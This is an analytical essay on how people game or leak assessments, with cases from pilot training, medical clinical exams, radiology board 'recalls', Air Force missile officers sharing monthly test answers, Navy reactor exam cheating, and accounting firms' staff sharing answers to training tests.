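Evidence-based training deals more directly with unfamiliar emergencies. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, published a manual on it in 2013. Under this approach, airlines use data from accidents, incidents and ordinary flights to decide what pilots need to practise. Training starts with an evaluation during a realistic flight, continues with a set of essential manoeuvres and ends with varied scenarios. The manual recommends varying both the type of event and when it occurs.

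Instructors grade general competencies that matter in many emergencies. ICAO lists eight, including manual flying, communication, workload management and situation awareness. The Dutch aerospace centre NLR explained the reasoning in a report on startle and surprise for EASA, the European regulator. The report describes how researchers analysed 638 incident and accident reports and concluded that almost anything can cause a harmful surprise. NLR's researchers therefore thought it unwise to tie surprise training to particular events.

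After an Air France Airbus A330 stalled and crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, most airlines changed their training to simulate what had happened on board, according to Inside Science. This prepares pilots for a repeat of that accident, but it also adds another emergency to those they can predict.

Data from evidence-based training are harder to interpret than manoeuvre grades. An instructor can measure how much height a pilot lost in a stall, but two instructors may disagree about the pilot's situation awareness. *Action-Oriented Pilot Training*, which draws on interviews at five airlines, warns that non-technical skills are difficult to assess reliably because their definitions are vague and subjective.

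It is unclear whether either programme has made pilots better at handling surprises. Airlines in the Advanced Qualification Program must collect enough data to show that their training is at least as safe as standard training, but they need not show any improvement. Accident figures are little help because airline accidents are so rare. Petitt (2018), in *Structural Redesign of Pilot Training for Aviation Safety in Automated Aircraft*, argues that measuring safety by the absence of accidents leaves people with no numbers to show that training needs to improve. Petitt also notes that the programme allows airlines to shorten their training. Comparing airlines inside and outside it could therefore confuse the effect of better checks with the effect of less practice.

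A study from the CAA, the British regulator, found that competence-based training was becoming more common, but could not determine how far airlines had adopted the most advanced methods. The best evidence so far for using unpredictable scenarios comes from small simulator experiments.

### The case for standard scenarios

Rehearsal works for the emergencies it covers. In a review of how stress affects pilots, NASA (2015) noted that airline pilots often practise engine failures and handle them fairly reliably in flight. Pilots also practise the first response to an engine fire, but rehearsal helps less with what to do next, because that depends on the weather, the remaining fuel and where they are.

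If scenarios were random, examiners could no longer be sure that every pilot had practised the critical manoeuvres. Suppose pilots were checked every six months on 4 emergencies drawn at random from a list of 20. Over three years, about a quarter of pilots would never be tested on an engine failure on take-off, and the same would be true of each other emergency on the list.

Fairness matters too, because a pilot's job can depend on the result. For the FAA's surprise stall, Schroeder and colleagues used three software models of the same aircraft, and the model made a statistically significant difference to how far the aircraft rolled and how much height it lost. A pass mark based on height lost would have favoured pilots who happened to fly the gentler models. Airlines face a similar problem when they change scenarios from year to year, because they cannot tell whether falling grades mean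 weaker pilots or harder scenarios.

Examiners can vary a check without leaving its content to chance. In Landman's 2018 experiment, both groups practised the same types of failure, but the varied group met them in different circumstances and, in the first run of each pair, without knowing which failure was coming. A check could likewise include an engine failure for every pilot but vary its timing, which engine fails and the weather. The airline would first need to try the versions on comparable pilots to make sure they were about equally hard. A crew should stop the take-off if an engine fails just before the aircraft reaches its decision speed but continue if it fails just after, so those two versions test different things.

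A more radical surprise, such as the stall on the approach to Washington, would be harder to grade fairly. An airline could use it only for training at first and collect results before letting it affect anyone's licence. The airline would also need several such surprises, because the first crews to face one will probably tell their colleagues.

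## Clinical skills exams whose cases candidates pass on

Medical schools often give the same practical exam to successive groups over several days, so they have studied for decades what happens when candidates tell colleagues about the exam. The usual format is the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), which dates from 1975. Students move round a circuit of rooms, known as stations, and spend a fixed time in each, often about ten minutes. In one room, an actor playing a patient may describe chest pain, and the student has to question and examine the patient and suggest a diagnosis. An examiner marks the performance.

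Examiners have traditionally marked from a checklist of things a good doctor would ask or do. Suppose an actor plays a woman who is suddenly short of breath. One item on the list is a question about recent long journeys, because hours of sitting still can cause a blood clot that travels to the lungs. The examiner awards the point assuming that a student who asks has thought of a clot. But a student whose friend sat the exam earlier and mentioned "the woman with the clot" can ask about flights and get the same point without working out the diagnosis. The examiner then learns little about how the student would manage the next breathless patient, who may have asthma.

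Examiners at the University of Greifswald in Germany saw something similar in their three-day general practice OSCE. Many students who came after the first round worked faster and faster and jumped to conclusions from facts the actor had not told them, according to *Fairness and objectivity of a multiple scenario objective structured clinical examination* (Spanke, Raus and colleagues, 2019). They settled on a diagnosis before they had finished taking the history or examining the patient. The examiners also found blogs where students who had finished the exam gave hints to those still waiting.

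### Leaking stations on purpose

Researchers have deliberately leaked stations to see how much it helps candidates. In one randomised experiment, 76 third-year medical students took an eight-station OSCE. Beforehand, some received no information, some a list of the station topics, and some detailed information about the content.

| Part of the mark | No information | List of topics | Detailed content |
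|---|---|---|---|
| Checklists | 60.3% | 64.9% | 79.1% |
| Rating scales | 77.6% | 82.6% | 83.1% |
| Oral questions | 48.6% | 64.3% | 88.8% |
| Total | 67.4% | 73.6% | 81.8% |

Scores rose by about 6 points when students had only the list of topics and by about 14 when they had the detailed content. The detailed content added 19 points to the checklist score and 40 to the oral questions, but less than 6 to the rating scales, where it helped hardly more than the list of topics. A student who knows the case can ask the right questions and give the right answers, but may not handle the patient much better. Each group had only about 25 students, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

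Researchers found a smaller effect in an earlier experiment, from 1999. They leaked the checklists or coached students for three of six stations, and these students did about 7% better than a control group (reported in Burt, Abel and colleagues, 2016, *Order effects in high stakes undergraduate examinations*).

Leaks seem to help candidates less when a station has no hidden answer. Some universities select students through a circuit of short interviews, arranged like an OSCE. *The effect of defined violations of test security on admissions outcomes* (Reiter, Salvatori and colleagues, 2006) reports two studies of prior knowledge in these interviews. In the first, a real admissions round with 384 applicants, each half of the group received the opening text of one of two trial stations two weeks early. The second followed 38 people who had applied for both occupational therapy and physiotherapy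 and so went through the same seven stations twice in one day. Neither kind of prior knowledge made a statistically significant difference to the ratings. Thirty-eight people are too few to rule out a modest gain, but the larger study is fairly reassuring about interviews. It is less relevant to a station where one word from a friend, such as "appendicitis", gives away most of the problem.

These experiments also differ from ordinary gossip because the researchers supplied accurate material. A student leaving a real exam has not seen the checklist and may have got the diagnosis wrong.

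### Five years at Cambridge and six at Glasgow

Burt and colleagues looked for signs of leaks in the results of three OSCEs at the University of Cambridge from 2009 to 2013. Each year about 150 to 160 students took each exam over two or three days, and the stations were identical each day. The school did not keep students who had finished away from those who had yet to take the exam. The researchers had 2,331 results for whole exams and 20,078 for single stations.

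Students who started later were no more likely to pass overall. This means little on its own, because 97% of students passed. Burt and colleagues calculated that if the true pass rate had been 96.5% on the first day and 98.5% on the second, they would have had less than a 50% chance of detecting the difference. The results for single stations are more informative. In paediatrics, students passed 87.2% of stations on the first day and 89.6% on the second, and their average score was nearly 2 points higher. In obstetrics and gynaecology, the station pass rate fell from 85.8% to 83.8%, though this could easily be chance. In the final-year exam, results hardly differed between the days.

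Burt and colleagues' conclusion that there was little need for quarantine goes further than their data allow. In 2010, the odds of passing a station in the final-year exam were twice as high on the second day as on the first, and in 2012 they were half as high. Leaks cannot plausibly halve anyone's odds, so something else must vary a good deal between days, perhaps the examiners or, as Burt and colleagues suggest, the weather. Differences of that size could hide a modest benefit from leaks. The study does make it unlikely that leaks give a large benefit every year.

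At the University of Glasgow, students who sat the exam on later days did better. Ghouri, Boachie and colleagues (2018), in *Gaining an advantage by sitting an OSCE after your peers*, analysed six years of final exams, each with 32 to 50 stations, taken by a total of 1,505 students. The odds of passing a station rose by 20% with each day of the exam. At that rate, if 85% of students passed a station on the first day, about 92% would pass on the fifth.

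The university had told students not to discuss the stations and threatened disciplinary action if they did. Ghouri and colleagues still thought collusion was the most probable explanation, but they could not rule out others. Students may have got used to the exam, or examiners may have become more generous, although few examiners worked for more than half a day.

The length of the exam may partly explain why the two universities got different results. At Glasgow it lasted four or five days, and a clear advantage appeared only between students examined at least three days apart. At Cambridge it lasted two or three days, so students had less time to pass on the cases. Still, a steady rise of 20% a day would fit the Cambridge results only in paediatrics.

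Ghouri and colleagues also found that weaker students gained most. In their statistical model, strong students would pass on any day, while a few students near the pass mark had a chance of passing that ranged from 10% to 90% depending on their timetable. They warned that these extreme figures may be inaccurate. Weaker students may have gained most without seeking out more tips, because a few extra points can only change the result of candidates near the pass mark, whom examiners most need to judge correctly.

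### Yesterday's diagnosis

Average marks can stay level even when many students share exam content. Ghouri and colleagues describe an earlier two-day OSCE for 255 third-year students at a British medical school, where students reported collusion on an online discussion board. Overall marks did not differ significantly between the two days. But the examiners had changed the slide at a pathology station overnight, and on the second day 82 students gave the diagnosis that had been correct on the first. If about half the class sat the exam that day, nearly two in three of them gave the old answer. A few may have made the mistake unaided, but the number is hard to explain unless many had learned the answer beforehand.

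As this accidental trap suggests, leaks help less than people expect partly because some of the information is wrong or out of date. Students also have little time to use it. Someone who hears the diagnosis the evening before the exam won't have time to learn how to listen to a heart. Students who rush to the known answer may also skip questions that carry marks, as the examiners at Greifswald noticed.

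Even candidates who have seen the questions before may gain little if they don't know the answers. Health Education England's *Likelihood of examination success relating to exam re-sits, timing and frequency* found that candidates who resat long tests of professional knowledge gained no advantage from seeing the same items again. Their scores generally improved, by up to 0.3 or 0.4 standard deviations, but the review attributed this to further study.

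Stations that examiners reuse for years face a more organised threat. Doctors who trained abroad and want to work in Britain take an OSCE called PLAB 2, and an online industry helps them prepare. Homer (2024) analysed more than 18,000 observations of over 750 PLAB 2 stations between 2016 and 2023, allowing for differences between examiners. Stations became about 11% easier per 100 uses. Homer judged that leaks probably had quite a small effect, which seems right for most stations. The data contain about 24 observations per station, so if each observation is one use, a typical station became less than 3% easier. The effect would be larger for a station used 100 times, and Homer suggested retiring stations after a set number of uses.

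The figure may also be too low. The General Medical Council, which runs the exam, withdraws a station that repeatedly has an unusually high pass rate, according to the *PLAB External Examiner Report 2025* by Cope and Cullen (2025). If it was already doing so during the years Homer studied, the most widely leaked stations would have dropped out of the data early.

### The same complaint with a different cause

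At Greifswald, Spanke and colleagues tried to make leaked information less useful rather than stop the leaks. Four weeks before the exam, they published the five complaints that the actors would present (chest pain, abdominal pain, back pain, fatigue and acute cough). Each complaint had two or three possible causes, and the examiner picked one at random before each student came in. The chest pain could be a threatened heart attack, acid reflux or a harmless pain where the ribs meet the breastbone. A student who relied on a friend's tip that it was reflux would often be wrong, so students still had to question and examine the patient to find the cause.

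An obvious objection to varying the cause of a complaint is that students no longer take the same exam. Spanke and colleagues measured the effect on grades, which ran from 1 (excellent) to 5 (fail), among 169 students and 23 examiners. Average grades for different causes of the same complaint differed by 0.03 to 0.4. The largest gap was between threatened heart attack and reflux, and students whose patients had appendicitis also did about 0.3 worse than those whose patients had gastroenteritis. They suspected that examiners penalized the same mistake more heavily when it could have killed the patient.

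The choice of examiner mattered far more. After allowing for students' skill at the other stations, the cause of the complaint accounted for 4% to 9% of the variation in grades at a station, and the examiner for 20% to 50%. The strictest and most lenient examiners differed by more than a whole grade on average. Only one examiner marked each performance, and examiners had received only 15 to 30 minutes of instruction in the new format, so better training might narrow the gap. But a school that accepts differences of this size between examiners has little reason to reject varied cases as unfair. The airlines' worry that some pilots would never face the critical emergencies if these were chosen at random is also smaller here, because every student meets every complaint.

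It is less clear whether the new format worked. Spanke and colleagues had the impression that students took fuller histories and hurried less throughout the three days, but they did not measure this objectively. They did not believe that students had stopped exchanging information. The checklist for a complaint was also the same whatever the cause, so a student who learned the chest pain list could collect most of its points from any patient with chest pain. This may be tolerable, since a general practitioner should ask roughly that full set of questions, but the points would not show that the student had understood the replies.

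Cope and Cullen describe a different remedy for that problem. The people who write PLAB 2 stations have stopped using checklists, and examiners now judge broad areas of performance using short descriptions of each level. The leak experiment supports this choice, since full prior knowledge raised rating-scale scores much less than checklist scores. Broad judgments leave examiners more room to disagree, so the Council also compares each examiner's marks with those of colleagues.

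Other exams use different stations for different groups. The University of Sharjah held its OSCEs by video call in 2020, with two successive groups of students in each subject. *Assessing the utility and efficacy of e-OSCE among undergraduate medical students* (Shorbagi, Sulaiman and colleagues, 2022) describes how the organisers wrote new stations of equivalent content for the second group. The organisers also called that group into an online briefing an hour before the first group finished, so that the two had little chance to talk. A medical school in New Zealand made a similar change after students allegedly continued to share stations despite tighter security. It detected no further breaches, though sharing can go undetected. New stations take time to write, and examiners can't tell whether the second group had an easier exam unless they try the stations out first.

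### The radiologists' recalls

Written exams for qualified doctors leak over much longer periods. In January 2012, CNN reported that trainee radiologists were memorising American Board of Radiology exam questions and writing them down afterwards for the next year's candidates, in collections they called "recalls". A complaint to the board by Matthew Webb, an Army doctor, had prompted the investigation. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *CNN investigation targets radiology board exam cheating*, CNN obtained at least 15 years' worth of questions and answers, some arranged as slide presentations, from a website for trainees and a shared military server.

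The recalls were useful because the board reused so many questions. Its executive director, Gary Becker, told CNN that about half were the same from year to year. In the earlier invented referee example, knowing half the answers in advance raised a score from 60% to 80%. Real recalls would have helped less, since candidates remembered some questions badly. A month later, CNN found the same practice among dermatologists and reported that the usefulness of the answers depended on how accurately people had memorised them (summarised in AuntMinnie's *CNN: Dermatologists share exam answers, too*). No published figures show how many radiologists passed because of recalls. The American College of Radiology objected that CNN's report on radiologists had smeared the whole specialty.

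Trainees had to agree not to share questions before they took the exam, so this was cheating as well as gaming, but many radiologists did not see it that way. Leonard Berlin, a senior radiologist in Illinois, told Yee, in *Controversy erupts over CNN article on board 'recalls'*, that every academic centre probably had a file of old questions and that using them was simply how trainees educated themselves. Anonymous radiologists on the same website argued that the board had never published a study guide, had known about the recalls for years and had tacitly allowed them to serve as one. According to Radiology Business' *Army Medical Students Cheated on Rad Board Exam, CNN Reports*, the Army acknowledged in a statement that programme directors at Webb's hospital knew of the practice and that a few had arranged it.

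The argument about the missing study guide has some force, because candidates will look for old questions if they have no other way of finding out what an exam covers, but it does not excuse memorising the answers. Becker took roughly the same view, conceding that people had used recalls to guide their studying but calling it cheating to memorise exact questions and answers in order to pass. In practice the two are very hard to separate when half the question bank returns every year, because someone who revises from the recalls will remember some of the answers whether or not they mean to.

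The board had already sent a new security policy to training programmes in April 2011, nine months before the broadcast (AuntMinnie's *CNN finds evidence of board exam cheating*), and had been working since December 2007 on new computer-based exams to begin in 2013. Becker said these would test whether doctors could interpret images and carry out image-guided procedures, instead of whether they could memorise facts. That brings the exam closer to the job, but candidates can also memorise an image and its diagnosis, so security depends more on how often the board reuses its cases than on whether they contain images.

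The change also removed the oral exam, in which an examiner discusses cases with the candidate. Berlin thought this was a mistake, because examiners learn something about candidates' knowledge and professionalism by talking to them. An examiner can also ask why a candidate chose a diagnosis, and someone who has only memorised the answer will struggle to explain. According to Becker, in *American Board of Radiology Response to CNN story on Test Recalls*, the board wanted to remove concerns about possible bias in oral exams. The large differences between examiners at Greifswald suggest that such concerns are reasonable.

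### A few questions at a time

American specialists used to keep their certificates current by passing an exam every ten years. Most specialty boards have since replaced that exam with regular short questions, or offer these as an alternative. The American Board of Radiology began sending diagnostic radiologists a couple of questions a week in 2019. Since 2022, the American Board of Internal Medicine has offered its doctors 30 questions a quarter, which they can answer online from anywhere. They usually have four minutes for each question and may look things up, but may not ask another person.

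Spreading the questions over years removes much of the reason to collect recalls. A doctor answers several hundred questions in that time, so knowing a few in advance makes little difference, and one bad week does not end a career. Getting questions every few weeks also gives doctors less opportunity to revise for a check and then forget the material, as private pilots seem to do.

However, doctors can hand off the questions more easily at home, where no invigilator watches them. Looking something up within four minutes is part of medical work, and an open-book score measures that skill reasonably well unless a colleague or a chatbot supplies the answer, as has happened with accountants' training tests.

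Some evidence links the older exam scores to the care patients received. *Association Between Maintenance of Certification Examination Scores and Quality of Care for Medicare Beneficiaries* (Holmboe and colleagues, 2008) compared internists' scores with the treatment of their older patients. Patients of doctors in the top quarter were somewhat more likely to have the recommended diabetes checks and breast screening than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter. Rates of cholesterol testing in people with heart disease did not differ. Routine testing is a rough measure of a doctor's knowledge because it depends partly on how well the practice sends out reminders. The internists also took that exam under supervision, and the relation may be weaker for open-book answers given at home.

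## Missile launch officers who shared answers to monthly tests

In January 2014 the US Air Force discovered that nuclear missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing the answers to tests that most of them could apparently have passed without help. Malmstrom is one of three bases that each look after 150 Minuteman III missiles. It had about 190 launch officers, mostly lieutenants in their twenties. Launch officers go on duty in pairs about eight times a month in underground control centres, where they monitor the missiles, work through checklists, deal with faults and wait for a launch order.

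Every month the launch officers took three written tests of about 30 questions each and a graded simulator session on the same procedures. The pass mark for the written tests was 90%. Officers who failed could not return to duty until they retrained and passed. Some of the tests covered emergency war orders, the messages that tell a crew to target or launch its missiles.

### Two years of text messages

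*Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring* (Burns, 2014) reports that investigators called four junior officers "the librarians" because most of the sharing went through them. They sent answers to colleagues by text message, and one text included a photograph of a classified answer. Officers could take their phones into the testing area. The messages were sent from November 2011 to November 2013. Some officers took part once and others many times.

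The Air Force discovered the sharing by chance while investigating illegal drugs. Messages on the phones of two officers in California led investigators to others at six bases, including Malmstrom, where they found test answers on phones. Inspectors had visited Malmstrom the previous October, after it failed a security exercise, and reported no errors, although officers were still sharing answers at the time. The base's commander, Colonel Robert Stanley, said that everyone was leaving with "a perfect score", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

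Published counts of the officers involved differ because the inquiry grew and officials counted different things. The first figure comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Department of Defense Press Briefing on the Status of Air Force Investigations* (2014), the second from its *Defense Department Press Briefing in the Pentagon Briefing Room by Secretary James* (2014), and the February figures from the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014). The last row comes from Harper's *9 nuclear missile wing leaders fired; commander resigns* (2014).

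| Date in 2014 | Officers | Whom the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| January 15 | 34 | One who sent answers, 16 who received them and 17 who admitted at least knowing |
| January 30 | 92 | Anyone suspected of taking part, or of knowing and not reporting it; about 40 were thought to be directly involved |
| February 26 | 79 | Those against whom investigators upheld an allegation, out of 88 cases reviewed |
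| March 27 | 82 | Allegations upheld by then, out of 100 officers implicated; nine were cleared and nine cases were still open |

Some press reports give a figure of 91, which is probably the 100 officers minus the nine who were cleared. Even the 79 includes officers who knew about the sharing but never used an answer, so it is wrong to say that 79 officers cheated.

### How 90% became 100%

The Air Force's investigators blamed a culture in which senior leaders wanted no mistakes. *Organizational Dysfunction in the US Air Force* (Fujii-Takamoto, 2016) quotes at length from their report, which describes how this affected the tests. A quiet shift gives a commander almost nothing to judge an officer by, because good and mediocre crews both hand over working missiles in the morning, so the monthly test scores were an easy substitute. Commanders also wanted high averages to show their superiors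 that the unit was ready for inspection.

Deborah Lee James, the Secretary of the Air Force, said after visiting all three bases that commanders used the scores as the main, and sometimes the only, basis for promotion. An officer who always scored 100% would move ahead of one who sometimes scored 95%. Lieutenant Daniel Sharp, at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, recalled being told that a score of 90 made him "a D student", according to NPR's *To Stop Cheating, Nuclear Officers Ditch The Grades* (2014).

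A competent officer could not consistently get perfect scores honestly. An officer who knows 95% of the material will pass a 30-question test about 94% of the time but answer every question correctly only about one time in five. The chance of three perfect tests in a month is about one in a hundred. The difference between 97% and 100% is a single question, so a commander who ranked good officers by score was partly measuring luck and access to shared answers. Each officer who used those answers made the honest ones look worse. Edward Warren, a former launch officer, told NPR that officers could either accept the consequences "and not have much of a career" or join in.

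The investigators also found that leaders had tacitly condoned bending the rules. Crew commanders and test supervisors would "take care of" junior officers who might otherwise miss a perfect score. Some instructors at the initial training school in California had led students to expect help with tests at their first base. Launch officers work as a team on duty, and helping a colleague with a test can feel like loyalty. Accounting staff have also helped colleagues with tests.

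According to the Observer-Reporter's *Air Force nuclear test cheating related to flawed leadership*, 60.2% of the launch officers whom investigators surveyed agreed to some extent that their squadron's leaders knew of improper behaviour. "Improper behaviour" could mean many things, and the survey came after the scandal, so the figure does not show how many officers thought their leaders knew about the text messages. The investigators concluded that no commander had known about the messages.

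Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear forces, put more weight on individuals, arguing that the incident would probably never have happened without the four officers at the centre. Fujii-Takamoto objected that four people cannot account for the other 85 cases. The four officers could account for the scale of the sharing, since one person with a phone can send answers to a whole squadron. But they can't explain why, for two years, none of the dozens of colleagues who knew stopped it by reporting it.

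It is also unclear whether the problem was confined to Malmstrom. Wilson said that the Air Force had asked every launch officer at all three bases about shared test material and found none elsewhere. However, it did not search phones at the other bases, and the cheating at Malmstrom was discovered through a phone. Former officers told NPR that people had cheated at F.E. Warren too.

### What the retest showed

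The Air Force retested its launch officers within 48 hours, without notice, using a test from higher headquarters instead of the individual bases. Of the 472 officers who took it, 95.6% passed and 21 failed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam*. The Pentagon's press secretary said this was in line with earlier averages. The average score was also about 95%, and some accounts confuse it with the pass rate.

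Air Force leaders took this as proof that the officers knew their jobs and had cheated only to look perfect. Adam Lowther, one of the investigators, wrote a year later, "None cheated to pass an exam" (Lowther (2015), in *A year later*). The explanation fits what officers at all three bases said about the pressure to score 100%. An inspection at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota later the same month also supports it. In that inspection, 99% of the officers passed another written test, and inspectors found no defects in 12 simulator evaluations.

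But the retest provides the least information about the officers whose competence was most in doubt. The 34 officers implicated by the time of the retest had lost their certification and did not take it. Investigators identified the other 58 of the 92 later, so most of them presumably took it, but the published results do not separate them from the rest of the force. All 21 failures could have come from this group, which would mean that more than a third of them failed. That is unlikely, but the overall pass rate would be the same.

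For the same reason, the match with earlier averages is weak evidence. About 40 of some 500 officers across the three bases were thought to be directly involved. Even if all of them had needed the answers to pass, sharing would have raised the overall pass rate by only about 8 percentage points, and by much less if only a few had needed them.

The officers could also have leaked the retest, since it took two days. The running totals suggest that they did not. Three of the first 100 officers failed. By the end of the first day 11 of 277 had failed, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Defense Department Press Briefing* the next morning. The failure rate was therefore 3% in the first group, 4.5% in the next 177 and 5.1% in the last 195. If early candidates had been passing on the questions, it should have fallen, as it did over the days of the medical exam at Glasgow. (These differences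 are small enough to be chance, and few officers would have dared to share answers that week.)

More seriously, the monthly tests and the retest may not have measured the ability to do the job. The retest covered the same kind of material in the same way, so if officers could pass the monthly tests by learning facts they could not use, they could pass the retest that way too. The officers thought the tests had little to do with their work. In a 2013 inspection at Minot, crews earned the equivalent of a D for launch operations in a simulator, the Durango Herald reported, and the base took 17 officers off duty the next month. If Minot's officers were passing their written tests at the usual rate, most of them had good scores at the time.

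David Martin of CBS asked James what the point of the test was if officers could cheat on it so widely without affecting the mission. She replied that the retest had given the Air Force confidence and that colleagues had to cover the missing officers' shifts. Neither point really answers his question. If nearly all the officers were competent, the test could still identify the few who were not, but only if those few did not have the answers.

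The Air Force already had much of the evidence to decide between the two explanations, because every launch officer received a simulator grade each month during the two years the answers circulated. If officers who used shared answers did as well in the simulator as the others, they probably cheated to look good; if they did worse, some of them were hiding a lack of skill. Crews may have rehearsed those sessions, as airline pilots do before their checks, so a better comparison would put both groups through unfamiliar faults without warning. A written test that mixed old questions with new ones on the same procedures, as the NASA experiment with student pilots did, would show how much the officers had merely memorised.

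### Pass or fail, then no monthly test

The Air Force removed nine commanders at Malmstrom for poor supervision, though none had taken part in the cheating, and Stanley resigned. Sixteen launch officers lost pay and received a reprimand, and most of the others received milder penalties. The headquarters above the three bases took over writing the tests, and the Air Force replaced scores with a grade of pass or fail.

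Pass-or-fail marking addresses the reason officers gave for cheating, since nobody can gain a promotion by turning 95% into 100%. An officer who expects to fail with 85% still has a reason to cheat. Commanders also can no longer see that someone has slipped from 99% to 91%, but that seems a small loss because the scores partly reflected luck and cheating.

By early 2015 the Air Force had replaced the monthly written tests with an extra simulator session, where crews could practise whatever they were weak at without being taken off duty for mistakes. James had complained that the bases no longer distinguished training from testing, and the change restored that distinction. Wilson planned to model formal evaluations on those for aircrews, who every 17 months take an open-book test, a closed-book test and a simulator check, and then fly a mission with an evaluator watching. He also considered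 giving launch officers a master file of important questions to study. That makes sense for emergency steps they have to know by heart, but for anything else it would have the same weakness as the FAA's published question bank.

Assessment would still affect promotions. NPR reported in July 2014 that simulator performance and an officer's reputation among colleagues would count for more. Good simulator performance is harder to share by text message than a list of answers. But if commanders start ranking crews by small differences in simulator grades, crews will have a reason to find out the scenarios in advance.

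There is little evidence on the effects. Lowther went back to the three bases after a year, interviewed more than 50 people and found "a stark contrast". But he had helped write the recommendations, and he gave no measure of whether officers had become more skilled or more honest. He called the long-term effects uncertain.

### The Navy's reactor instructors

News of the cheating at Malmstrom led to the exposure of a similar scheme in the Navy within weeks. At a training site in Charleston, South Carolina, experienced sailors who taught reactor operation had been cheating on the exam that qualified them as engineering watch supervisors. Someone had taken a master file of tests from a Navy computer before 2007, and sailors passed it around by email and on memory sticks. It held all 600 answers to five versions of the exam, according to *Navy kicks out 34 for nuke cheating ring* (Burns, 2014).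 The Navy used the five versions in a predictable order and had barely changed the questions since 2004, although its rules required frequent changes. Colleagues told each candidate which version to expect.

Malmstrom's tests followed each month's training, so the officers there needed a steady supply of new answers. At Charleston, one stolen file was enough for at least seven years. The Navy could have made that file useless by writing new questions, but at Malmstrom the librarians would have sent out the new answers. *34 Sailors Expelled After Naval Reactors Cheating Investigation* (Bradley, 2014) reports that the Navy's investigators still thought better security would not be enough and also wanted measures to reduce the motive for cheating.

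The Navy implicated 78 sailors, later clearing 32 and expelling 34. The cheating came to light because one sailor read about Malmstrom and became more afraid of being caught than of speaking up. He had hesitated before because he thought so many others were involved. Seven sailors who knew about the cheating told investigators they had kept quiet for fear of repercussions.

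## Accounting staff who let colleagues or AI answer training tests

Accountants who audit companies have to keep training for as long as they practise. In the United States, state licensing boards typically require 120 hours of courses every three years. Large accounting firms teach many of these courses online and end them with a test that staff take at their own computers. Nobody supervises the test, so a colleague or an AI system can easily supply the answers. Some of the newest courses are about AI, and at least one large firm tests staff on them in the same way.

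### Answers from colleagues

At KPMG's American firm, staff who had passed a test often sent their answers to colleagues who had not yet taken it. KPMG admitted this in a settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), most of the sharing was among junior staff, but partners in charge of audits also took part, and some asked their subordinates for answers. Until November 2015, some staff also lowered the pass marks of their own tests. Twenty-eight people did so at least four times, and some passed with fewer than a quarter of their answers right, which is no better than guessing if each question had four options.

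The cheating extended to training that the SEC had ordered in 2017, after KPMG failed to audit an oil and gas company properly. KPMG later made everyone who needed that training take the tests again. The SEC's order does not give the results of these retests, which would have shown how many people could pass without help.

Unlike the launch officers at Malmstrom, KPMG's staff needed only a passing score, not a perfect one, and they had three attempts. After a second failure the firm told the person's performance manager, and after a third the person could do no audit work until they had retaken the course and passed. Staff also understood that failing could reduce their pay. These penalties were real, but even someone who expected to pass could save time by using a colleague's answers. In *Deloitte, PwC and EY fined for exam fraud, now under intensive supervision* (2025), the Dutch Authority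 for the Financial Markets (AFM) named time pressure and commercial interests among the causes of similar cheating in the Netherlands. Using shared answers is therefore weak evidence that someone didn't know the subject, but the sharing meant that the firm could no longer tell from a pass who knew it.

The Dutch cases were larger. Ho reported in *US Audit Regulator Imposes Record Penalty on KPMG Netherlands for Exam Cheating* that more than 500 people at the firm were involved in the cheating between October 2017 and December 2022. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United States, fined the firm $25 million, which it called the largest fine in its history (PCAOB, 2024). The PCAOB's count of "hundreds" of people includes those who received questions or answers and did not report it, so some may never have used them.

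Some of the firm's leaders had staff sit beside them and help them with tests. The PCAOB's *In the Matter of Marc Hogeboom* (2024) describes how Hogeboom, then a partner, had a subordinate help him through an online test in 2018 that was part of mandatory training for people who supervise audits. By 2020 he headed the firm's audit practice, and several members of his team helped him in the same way. In 2021 a staff member sat next to the chairman of the supervisory board during two tests, and finished one of them after the chairman left for a meeting. Hogeboom and the firm settled without admitting or denying the findings.

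The firm's software recorded when people opened and completed their tests, but the firm checked only whether they had completed them. Someone who finished in two minutes, like the fastest candidates in the FAA's records, would have counted as trained. The firm did not specifically tell staff not to share answers until early 2021. In March 2022 it told regulators, without having investigated, that it had no indications of sharing. Four months later a whistleblower reported the sharing.

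The PCAOB also found that the overwhelming majority of those involved shared answers at least once after June 2019, when the SEC published its case against the American firm. About two-thirds of the period came after that date, so most of them would probably have shared answers after it even if the penalty had deterred a fair number of people. The finding therefore does not prove that the American penalty failed to deter them.

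In June 2025 the regulators announced similar findings about the Dutch firms of Deloitte, PwC and EY. The PCAOB (2025) reported that hundreds of people at each firm were involved between 2018 and 2022. It fined Deloitte and PwC $3 million each and EY $2.5 million. With so many people involved at four rival firms, the way the firms run their tests probably matters at least as much as the test-takers' character.

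It is less clear how much this harmed audits. The AFM fined a smaller firm, BDO Netherlands, €765,000 because employees shared answers and took tests together between 2018 and 2023. But it judged the consequences limited because internal exams played a fairly minor part in the firm's quality control. BDO Netherlands had made a plausible case that it ensured its employees' competence in several other ways. This is a fair point about the audits, but it also implies that the firm had learned little from the exams anyway. Cheating would do more harm at an employer that relies on a training test as its main evidence of competence.

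### Inspections of real audits

One alternative to testing accountants is to inspect their work. Every year, the PCAOB checks some of a firm's audits for faults, and it keeps its choices secret until it notifies the firm. KPMG's American firm did badly in these inspections. In 2013, inspectors found deficiencies in 23 of 50 audits. The firm then hired a member of the PCAOB's staff, who brought confidential material, including the list of audits the board planned to inspect.

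In March 2016 another PCAOB employee leaked the names of 13 clients. KPMG had already issued its audit reports on them but was still within the 45 days that auditing standards allowed for putting the files in order. Senior staff reviewed the files of seven banks and suggested changes, which the audit teams then considered. Better files could improve the inspection results but not the audits that investors were already relying on.

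Inspectors had often criticised how KPMG audited banks' provisions for bad loans. In 2016 they did not criticise the firm's work on general provisions, and they singled out two of the reviewed audits as unusually good. After KPMG reported the leak, the PCAOB inspected ten other bank audits as replacements and found faults in the bad-loan work in six of them.

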